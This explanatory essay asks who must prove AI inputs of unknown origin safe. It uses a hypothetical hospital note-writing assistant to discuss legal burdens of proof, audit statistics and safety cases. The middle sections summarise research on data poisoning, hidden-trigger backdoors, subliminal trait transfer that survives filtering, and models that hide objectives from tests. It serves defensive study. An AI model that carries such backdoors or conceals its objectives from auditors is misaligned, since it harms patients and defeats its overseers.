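# Who must produce safety evidence for unverified inputs in AI deployment decisions

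## What an unverified input is and what it means to carry the burden of proof

An unverified input is a part of an AI system whose origin or contents the party relying on it has not been able to confirm. Many AI products contain several, because the companies that sell them rarely train a model from scratch. They usually download or rent one, adapt it with data that other people collected, and connect it to software that somebody else maintains. When a hospital, carmaker or ministry then decides whether to use the product, someone carries the burden of proof, which is the duty to show that the parts are safe and to bear the consequences of failing to show it. Courts have long had rules for this burden, but the rules for AI are newer, differ between fields, and often leave open what happens when no evidence exists.

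The first difficulty in verifying an input is establishing its provenance, the record of where it came from, who made it, from what, and how it has changed since. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable AI models. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Downloads are a rough proxy for use, since automated software fetches many old models that nobody then runs, but the trend away from disclosure is clear enough. Much of the downloading is now of open-weight models, whose weights (the trained numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are public, usually without the training data. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of the open-model market, applies the term "open-weight" to any model with downloadable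 weights, whatever the licence and however little information comes with them. Longpre and colleagues also found that a growing number of intermediaries compress, adapt and repackage other people's models, so several parties may have handled a file before a buyer sees it.

### A hospital and its note-writing assistant

Suppose a hospital wants software that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical note. Gordon (2026) describes such a product in *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*. In her practice, a phone records the visit, speech recognition distinguishes the doctor's voice from the patient's, and a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) turns the transcript into a note in the standard format. The hospital finds a small firm that offers such a product cheaply. The firm downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on doctor–patient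 conversations that one of its engineers found online. Nobody at the firm knows who recorded the conversations or whether anyone altered them.

The example is invented, but there is a similar real case in which the model's maker was known. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported on Whisper, a downloadable speech-recognition model from OpenAI that sometimes makes up whole sentences. OpenAI had warned against using it in "high-risk domains", but a company called Nabla fine-tuned it on medical language, and by October 2024 over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's version.

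The hypothetical assistant contains every kind of input that matters in these disputes. The language model is one, and the conversations are a dataset. A component is ordinary software inside the product, such as an imported library that splits the audio into turns. A tool is something the model can call while it runs, such as a drug-name lookup. A service runs on someone else's computers. For example, the firm might send audio to a cloud transcription company and get text back without ever holding the transcription software. The kinds differ in how far anyone can check them. The firm can open the dataset and read it. It holds the model's parameters but cannot tell from them what the model will do. The transcription company could change its service, and the firm might never notice.

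An input can be unverified because its origin is unknown, because its contents are unknown, or, as in the hospital's case, for both reasons. Anyone can read the firm's conversations line by line and still not learn who wrote them or why. Conversely, a model may be known to come from a famous company that keeps its training data secret. Records can establish where an input came from, but unknown contents need inspection or testing even when the source is reputable, because reputable companies also make mistakes.

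### Who knows what

Five parties may stand around the assistant, and each sees a different part of it.

| Party | In the hospital's case | Well placed to know | Usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever trained the downloaded model | How training went, and which failures turned up in early tests | That a hospital is using the model, or for what |
| Integrator | The small firm | What it added and how it joined the parts | What went into the model before the download |
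| Deployer | The hospital | Its patients, their accents, how carefully its doctors check drafts | Limits that the developer or the firm found and kept quiet about |
| Importer | A distributor, if the firm is abroad | Who sold the product and which papers came with it | Whether the papers are accurate |
| Regulator | The medical-device authority | Patterns across many suppliers, and whatever it can compel them to hand over | Anything that no supplier wrote down |

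Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, trace the same chain (they call the small firm the "deployer" and the hospital the "user") and conclude that no single actor has a complete picture. They give three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the end of the chain. Suppliers keep it to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only when components are combined. For example, a speech recogniser that garbles a regional dialect may be a tolerable nuisance, and a language model that writes fluent prose may be harmless, but together they could turn a garbled sentence into a fluent false one.

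The roles also overlap. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, pointed out in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that a company that fine-tunes a model also becomes a developer, and may reduce or increase the dangers it inherited. So the small firm cannot simply shift responsibility to the original developer. It may also have more to do than a rival that pays for access to a closed model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open models, notes that most closed models served over the internet come with some safety mechanisms, such as content filters, which builders on open models have to supply themselves.

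### Four questions inside one phrase

For the hospital, "Who has the burden of proof?" involves four questions: who must produce evidence, who loses if the evidence is unconvincing, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens by default when there is not enough of it.

Lawyers already separate the first two. In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor distinguish the burden of production, the duty to put evidence forward, from the burden of persuasion, the risk of losing the issue if the decision-maker remains unconvinced. The same party usually carries both in civil cases, but they can split in a murder trial. A defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence. In procurement, similarly, the hospital might require the firm to hand over its test results while the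 hospital's own safety officer has to convince the board. If the board stays in doubt, the officer's recommendation fails, even though the firm did everything the hospital asked.

The burdens of production and persuasion also differ in how much evidence they require. Prakken and Sartor note that very little may be enough to meet a burden of production, whereas the burden of persuasion requires showing that a claim is "more probable than not" in civil cases and proving it beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones. A test report that is enough to put the assistant on the board's agenda may therefore not be enough to justify using it in the consulting room.

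The remaining question is the default, meaning what happens when the evidence does not settle the matter. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that when evidence is insufficient or contradictory, burden-of-proof rules determine who bears the consequences, so that no case goes undecided. A hospital can't avoid deciding either, because postponing the decision forever amounts to refusal. But it has an option that a court often lacks, which is to restrict use. It could allow the assistant only in routine follow-up visits, or only where a doctor compares each draft with the recording. The default therefore needs separate treatment, because saying that the firm "loses" if it fails to convince the hospital leaves open whether the product is banned, restricted or merely sold with a warning.

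England has a real example of refusal by default. According to SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent family doctors, NHS England gave notice in June 2025 that practices should not use note-writing products that fall short of its standards. SSLMCs reports that NHS England also said the deploying organisation or the individual clinician is liable for using one.

### Same evidence, opposite decisions

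The default can matter more than the evidence. Suppose the hospital will accept the assistant if no more than 2% of its notes contain an invented statement. A doctor checks 200 trial notes against the recordings and finds invented statements in 3 of them, or 1.5%, just inside the limit.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical test in which the legal presumption is the null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If the hospital presumes compliance, the null hypothesis is *p* ≤ 0.02, where *p* is the assistant's true rate of bad notes. An assistant exactly at the limit would produce 3 or more bad notes in 200 about 76% of the time, so the trial does not justify rejecting the presumption, and the hospital uses the product. If the hospital presumes non-compliance, the null hypothesis is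 *p* > 0.02. An assistant exactly at the limit would produce 3 or fewer bad notes about 43% of the time, which is far too often to rule out a bad product. The hospital therefore keeps this presumption too and does not use the product. The notes, the errors and the required degree of certainty are the same in both cases.

Nor is this a freak of the number 3. If the hospital tolerates a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting its presumption, it needs at least 8 bad notes in 200 to condemn an assistant that it presumed safe, and it needs a spotless sample to clear one that it presumed unsafe. Any count from 1 to 7 leaves the presumption standing, whichever presumption it was. With only 100 notes, even a spotless sample is too small to clear the assistant. (All of this supposes that the trial resembles ordinary use, which a deliberately hidden fault could defeat.)

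The presumption also affects how much evidence companies disclose. Cen and Alur observe that a company presumed compliant has no incentive to disclose anything, since more data can only help the auditor build a case against it. If the company is presumed noncompliant, it has an incentive to disclose enough to show that it complies. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law calls for statistical significance but does not specify the null hypothesis, and if auditors presume compliance, employers do best by releasing as little historical data as they can.

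### What counts as evidence

The hospital might ask for five kinds of evidence, and they are worth very different amounts.

Documentation is a written account of an input's training data, tests and known failures. It helps only if the right person reads it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recounts how critics showed that Amazon's face-recognition product falsely matched members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but that advice was deep in the manuals, and at least one police client said it had not known it needed to change the default setting.

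A supplier attestation is the supplier's own statement that it has met a requirement. It lets the buyer hold the supplier responsible later but adds no new facts about the product. NHS England keeps a registry of note-writing suppliers that relies on such statements. According to its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England carries out only preliminary checks for completeness and does not endorse any supplier.

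The hospital can also test the assistant on its own patients and in its own clinics, the one thing no supplier can do for it. NHS England asks organisations to continue this testing after purchase, to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and to check whether the product copes with different accents. However, a hospital will test only for the faults it can think of, so it may miss others.

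An independent auditor neither buys nor sells the system, and how much the auditor can learn depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's parameters to being able to inspect the car's parts as well. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit. Even full access to the trained model would not reveal how its makers developed it or what they intended.

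A record of past use is probably the most tempting of the five and the easiest to overrate. Nabla estimated that doctors had used its tool for 7 million visits, but it erased the original audio, citing data safety, so nobody could count how often the tool had made things up. That many visits are good evidence only if someone would have noticed the failures. Raji and colleagues give another example, a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals were using when outside researchers found it poorly calibrated in new settings.

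A buyer who wants to combine such materials may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its author must say which evidence supports which claim, so a reader can see which claims lack support.

### How the question entered AI policy

Two documents from the first half of the 2020s, both now historical, brought these ideas into the American debate. Raji and colleagues complained in 2022 that policymakers argued about whether AI was fair or explainable while taking for granted that it worked. They selected 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021, out of a crowdsourced database of over 800, in which the technology itself failed and caused harm. Because the incidents were selected for failure, they cannot show how often AI fails, and the systems involved are long out of date. The cases are still useful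 because they show who ended up having to prove what.

The clearest case comes from Britain, where in 2015 the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for cheats in English-language exams taken by foreign students, and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results and did not at first seek an expert opinion, but it started cancelling visas anyway. Some 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only a fraction of them did so by disproving the accusation. The government had relied on the tool without anyone having to show that it worked, which left thousands of people to show that it had failed in their own case. Raji and colleagues concluded that adequately assessing whether a product works should be a minimum condition of mass deployment.

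NTIA addressed this in a March 2024 accountability report that drew on more than 1,400 comments, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). The report's chapter *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) cites Raji and colleagues on the burden of proof and holds that those who put AI systems into the world "should be responsible for proving that those systems perform as claimed", throughout a system's life. NTIA considered both voluntary certification by an independent body and mandatory certification before release, which is in effect a licence. Some commenters wanted licences for the most powerful models, and OpenAI was among those who supported them for future ones. NTIA thought it impractical to certify every AI system, and it took seriously the objection that licences would protect established companies against newcomers.

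The report made recommendations, not rules, and the Trump administration has since gone in a different direction, as the auditing firm BABL AI notes in *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications*. The report also didn't settle which "AI actors" should prove their claims when several are involved. In the hospital's case, the unknown developer, the small firm and the hospital are all AI actors. NTIA said that they must share the work of supplying information and that how to divide it would need to be worked out elsewhere.

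Opinion has since leaned towards holding developers responsible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the typical respondent rated developers of general-purpose models "highly" or "primarily" responsible for nearly all of 24 risks, and also rated governments and standards bodies high for most of them. But being responsible for dealing with a risk is not quite the same as having to prove it is absent. Assigning either duty to the developer also doesn't help a hospital much if the developer is an anonymous account on a download site.

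## What tests can show about a model or dataset of unknown origin

If the developer is an anonymous account, the hospital has nobody to ask how the training went. It can still run the assistant on thousands of consultations, read the conversations the small firm used for fine-tuning and, because the model is open-weight, hire someone to examine the parameters. These checks would produce real evidence, but they are much better at exposing accidental faults than faults somebody has hidden.

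### What a spotless record proves

Suppose the hospital runs 3,000 consultations through the assistant, a doctor checks every note, and none contains an invented statement. If each note independently has probability *p* of containing one, the chance of finding none in *n* notes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For 3,000 notes, the bound is 0.1%. About 150 notes with no invented statements would be enough to meet the hospital's 2% limit.

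The bound is looser if the trials are not independent. For example, if 30 doctors supply 100 notes each and the assistant's failures depend entirely on the doctor's accent, the hospital has in effect run 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. The bound also doubles, to 0.2%, if the doctor checking the notes spots only half of the invented statements.

A careful hospital can reduce these ordinary problems. A much harder problem is that the bound covers only inputs like those tested. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an unusual phrase. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one consultation in a million. A trial of 3,000 consultations has a 0.3% chance of including it, so the compromised assistant passes 99.7% of the time. The bound is still correct, because the assistant does fail in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary consultations.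 But whoever planted the backdoor can use the trigger at will, and the assistant may fail every time they do.

The hospital also cannot realistically rule out a hidden trigger by testing. It would need about 3 million consultations for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. If the trigger is a string of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possible strings to try. Governments that evaluate imported models have the same problem.

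The trial also has to use the assembled product. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine a workplace chatbot to which an employee writes that she feels overwhelmed. One component retrieves her recent messages about deadlines and working late at night, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model then writes a crisis response. An offhand remark ends up as a formal report, even though each component could have passed its own test.

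### A backdoor from 250 documents

One way to plant a trigger is data poisoning, which means placing harmful material in training data to change a model's behaviour. Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data. For a large model, even a small percentage is an impractical amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reports the largest poisoning experiment up to that time. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest model trained on some 260 billion tokens.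 The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, or 72 models in all.

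To test whether an attack had worked, the team gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote (a measure of how improbable the text is). A rise of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, although the share of training tokens in those 250 documents fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model to 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

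The team then tested whether the result held for outputs other than gibberish. They further trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned samples again mattered far more than their share of the data. When the team tried phrases that resembled the trigger, the model mostly continued in English, so a tester who tries a phrase close to the trigger may see nothing unusual.

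The fine-tuning experiments are probably more relevant to the hospital, because its supplier fine-tuned a model on text of unknown origin. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned data, so it would have passed an ordinary acceptance test.

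The study supports only limited conclusions. The implanted behaviours were simple, and 13 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial developers apply afterwards, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier researchers found harder to implant. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into a training set. That should reassure a company that filters much of the public web more than a small firm that takes all its conversations from one website, because whoever runs the site controls the whole dataset.

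### Why reading the data may not clear it

If testing a model's behaviour can't rule out a trigger, the hospital might ask someone to read the training data, but a random sample of a large corpus would probably miss the poisoned documents. The poisoned documents in the study averaged 1,680 tokens. If the other documents were about as long, the largest model's corpus held some 155 million documents, and a person who read 3,000 at random would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. If all 3,000 were clean, the rule of three would put the poisoned share of the corpus below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But 0.1% of this corpus is 155,000 documents, roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed.

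An automated filter can scan every item in a dataset and should easily catch gibberish. But some data may change a model even though no single item looks suspicious.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described such a case in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", which started from the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but it often came to prefer them. The effect also occurs with other kinds of data. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the original work also used code and written-out reasoning, and reports a similar effect in models that process images. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, cite two studies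 in which a statistically significant degree of misalignment passed from teacher to student.

Researchers have since disagreed about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fragile by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. A number called the rank sets the add-on's size. Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 lists at many ranks. Transfer was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the question came with the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 13% when there was no instruction. The untrained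 model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the pattern across ranks and traced it to the learning rate (the size of each training step). Nief and colleagues had used one rate throughout, but small add-ons need bigger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the most. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

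Feng and colleagues seem to have the stronger case, at least about rank, because they could make the rival result appear and disappear. However, for each set-up they reported the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to an average, though a buyer who wants to rule something out should care about the worst case. They also asked their questions under the same default instruction as in training, so they did not refute the finding that transfer depends on wording.

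Either way, a buyer could not have learned from reading the lists how they would affect a model. The same lists barely affected one student and gave another a strong preference for cats. Whether a dataset is harmless can depend on the model and the training method, and the supplier may not know either. Feng and colleagues conclude that audits of synthetic data should consider how people will use it. So it makes little sense to put the whole burden of production on the data's supplier, since the small firm chose the model and the method and only it can test the combination.

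### When the filter knows the attack

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect almost disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, for example when they trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak. A firm that picked its base model independently of whoever made the data would therefore seem fairly safe.

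In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this restriction. They had the teacher model answer ordinary questions instead of continuing lists, and told it to be brief and to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target, using about 100 search patterns and a language model as judge. The remaining answers looked short and correct, such as one that converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit. Student models from several model families still acquired the preference in nearly every combination the team tried.

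The team tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. In one, they told a language model the target and exactly how the attack worked, and asked it to flag suspicious samples. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8%, although every sample came from a biased teacher. Filters given less information had flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so a rate of 5.8% is little evidence of an attack. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on the data. For students trained on clean data, that share stayed close to zero.

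| Target | 10% of samples removed at random | Filter that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The filters caught every poisoned sample in an older kind of attack, which inserts an odd trigger word, so they weren't simply bad filters. Another defence, a classifier that the team trained on the actual poison, eliminated the preference for Stalin but not the other three. No real defender would have such a classifier, because training it requires knowing the targets beforehand.

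Careful human readers might do better than these figures suggest. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test any, and Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle traces of the preference that people and language models can often pick out. Some are visible in the samples that the informed filter removed, such as a party checklist containing "bin liners", which an American would call trash bags. The attack also needs far more poisoned samples than the gibberish attack. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned samples, and when the team diluted them, the effect depended on the percentage that was poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned samples in 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their triggers, so an auditor cannot rely on a general rule about how much poison is too little to matter.

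### Looking inside the model

The hospital's last resort is to test the model itself, but there is a theoretical limit to what tests can show. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) established this limit with two main results about classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories). The paper considers a malicious trainer, which is the relevant threat when the model comes from an unknown account.

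One result concerns a buyer who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient procedure will find even one input on which the altered version behaves differently from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. Roughly, the altered classifier checks whether a valid signature is hidden in the input and changes its answer if so. To find such an input without the secret key, the buyer would have to forge a signature.

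The other result applies even when the buyer can inspect everything, including the parameters and the training data. For certain simple learning methods, the trainer can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, because all the tampering is in the random numbers the method uses. The proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem, related to those behind some newer encryption schemes, is hard to solve.

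If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a detector that works against every possible attacker. They don't show that all backdoors are undetectable. The stronger result covers specific methods, not the training of large language models, and a real attacker may be much less skilled than the one in the proof. An undetectable backdoor may also still be removable. Retraining the model with random numbers the buyer generated would defeat the second construction, though it would also remove most of the reason to download a model.

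Tests of detectors for particular attacks had mixed results in 2026. Draganov and colleagues poisoned versions of Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google, and then audited them. They first used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the model being tested and another judges the conversation. Its scores for the poisoned models were close to those for a clean one. Asking the model about its favourite things worked better. A judge model flagged 100% of these evaluations as suspicious when the tested model had the plain version of the attack, against 30% when it was clean.

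A false-alarm rate of 30% is very high for screening downloads. If one model in a hundred had this kind of poisoning and a buyer evaluated each model once, about 97 of every 100 alarms would be false.

The team also tried a technique that requires an open-weight model: they wrote the beginning of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue it. The results were mixed even on the plain attack. They also built a version with a backdoor, in which hints of Reagan in the question triggered a preference for Catholicism. Both the direct questions and the unfinished sentences did substantially worse on this version, and ordinary testing also misses hidden triggers of this kind.

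The alternative is to measure what happens inside the model while it answers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal signals to recognise, for example, deception. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises a set of experiments from 2025 in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. This is far better than asking the model questions, but the researchers could test the probes on responses they already knew were deceptive. A buyer looking for an unknown trigger has no examples of the behaviour it triggers, and if nobody sets it off during the audit, there may be no unusual signal to detect. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal signals before and after fine-tuning. The small firm could do this for its own fine-tuning, because it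 has both versions, but not for whatever the original developer did.

### Claims that behaviour cannot settle

Seth and Sankarapu base an argument about regulation on these difficulties. They object to using behavioural tests as evidence that something is absent. A model with a hidden objective that behaves well during testing leaves the same record as a model without one, so the two cannot be distinguished however many such records there are. A backdoor raises the same problem even if the model has no objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias or on errors under specified conditions. The hospital's trial of 3,000 notes is a good example of this use.

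They then examine 21 laws, standards and other governance documents. For each, they compare the model access that its accepted evidence requires with the access that independent evaluators can get, and they call the shortfall the "audit gap". They judge that every instrument has this gap for at least some of what it covers. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, comes closest to avoiding it, because most of what it covers can be measured from outside the model. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, is among the worst. They propose that developers who already give evaluators early access also provide evidence from inside the model, including probes, experiments that alter its internal signals, and comparisons from before and after safety training. An evaluator would reproduce the results in a secure computing environment. They think this is feasible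 today for some of the evidence on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

One objection is that other industries manage without such proof. Regulators approve aircraft based on tests and structured arguments, even though nobody can show that an aircraft will never crash. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, whereas no comparable limits exist for advanced AI. Their reply seems right for hidden objectives in a general-purpose model, but it is less convincing for a note-writing assistant that can only show text to a doctor.

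A more damaging objection is that many of these instruments never required proof of an outcome. Regulators often require a sound process, with documented risk management, traceable tests and incident reports, because such proof is unattainable. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be partly deliberate for this reason. But they maintain that, for the gravest risks, the assurances in the legal texts still go beyond what such a process can deliver.

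Seth and Sankarapu's own reading of SB 53 rather supports the objection. They say the law explicitly requires developers to provide a transparency report on how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The absence of hidden objectives is not among these duties, but Seth and Sankarapu infer that it is required because the report would otherwise mean nothing. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text. The paper is therefore stronger as a warning about what compliance proves than as an account of what the laws require. A developer can comply fully with SB 53 and still have a model with a hidden trigger, so the developer's report does not prove to a buyer that the model has none.

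A process requirement is a burden of production that a conscientious developer can meet. Requiring proof that a large language model has no backdoor would impose a burden of persuasion that nobody can currently meet, so the result would depend entirely on the default. A default of refusal would exclude every such model, including those from the most careful developers.

This defence of process works less well for a model of unknown origin. A known developer can show how it chose its data, who had access to the training run, and what it did about the failures it found. These records don't rule out a backdoor, but they give a buyer some reason to think that nobody had the chance to plant one. An anonymous account offers no such records. (Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their scheme assumes a provider who controls access to the model, and that open-weight models need a separate analysis.)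 Even after testing the assistant thoroughly, the hospital may still have to record the possible trigger as a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the claim that the assistant is safe.

The hospital does have one option that requires no knowledge of the model's internals, which is to use safeguards that limit the damage whether or not the model is sound. Some researchers argue for this approach, which they call AI control. The hospital could, for example, deny the assistant access to prescriptions and other patients' records, and have a doctor compare every draft with the recording. It would then have to show that these restrictions hold in daily use, which it can test for itself.

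## How a safety case treats a part its author cannot verify

Despite the defeater, the hospital can still ask the small firm for a safety case. The firm can try to show that the assistant is safe enough even though nobody can rule out a trigger in the downloaded model. How well this works depends mostly on what the firm chooses to claim about the model.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, including the Piper Alpha explosion and the King's Cross fire. Regulators moved from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting goals, and operators had to show how they met them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed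 the same approach for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The models they had in mind are now old, but later writers still start from their account.

### From the top claim down to the evidence

A safety case starts with a claim that the reader is supposed to accept, and works down to facts that the reader can check. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is material that establishes facts people can trust, such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. The firm's case for the note-writing assistant might look like this:

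| Element | Meaning | In the firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | What the reader is asked to accept | The assistant is safe enough to draft clinical notes |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim holds | This version, in routine follow-up visits at this hospital, with a doctor checking each draft |
| Sub-claims | Smaller claims that together imply the top claim | The speech recogniser copes with the hospital's patients; staff use the assistant only in follow-up visits; the language model has no harmful hidden behaviour |
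| Argument | Why the sub-claims are enough, and why the evidence supports them | A list of the ways a false statement could enter a record, with the sub-claim that deals with each |
| Evidence | Facts that the reader can check | The trial of 3,000 notes, and logs of where staff used the assistant |
| Assumptions | What the author takes as given | The doctors in the trial check drafts about as carefully as their colleagues |
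| Defeaters | Specific reasons for doubt | Nobody knows who trained the model, and testing cannot exclude a trigger |

The top claim has to specify how safe the system must be. Buhl and colleagues give the example of treating a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people is at least one in ten million. They also mention comparative targets, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver. The hospital could use its 2% limit on notes with invented statements, or require that the assistant's notes contain no more errors than the ones doctors type themselves.

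Safety case authors tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) identifies this fault in a published template for frontier models, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. The firm could easily make the same mistake by filing 3,000 clean notes under "no harmful hidden behaviour". The entry would look well supported, but the firm could not explain why a trial that probably never included the trigger would have revealed such behaviour.

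### Who writes it and who has to be convinced

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer from inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator accepts or rejects it. They assume that a system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer therefore carries the burdens of both production and persuasion, and the decision-maker refuses by default. Regulators in the countries they cite already license nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways this way, and must approve the safety case before anyone may build or operate.

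One of Buhl and colleagues' main reasons for having developers write the safety case is that developers know far more than regulators do about their own systems. They explicitly leave out companies that build products on other people's models, so the author they have in mind always holds the training records. Their reason applies poorly to the small firm, which has to write a case without those records. The hospital knows its own clinics better than the firm does, so it makes sense for the firm and the hospital each to write a case, as England's health service requires of manufacturers and the organisations that use their products.

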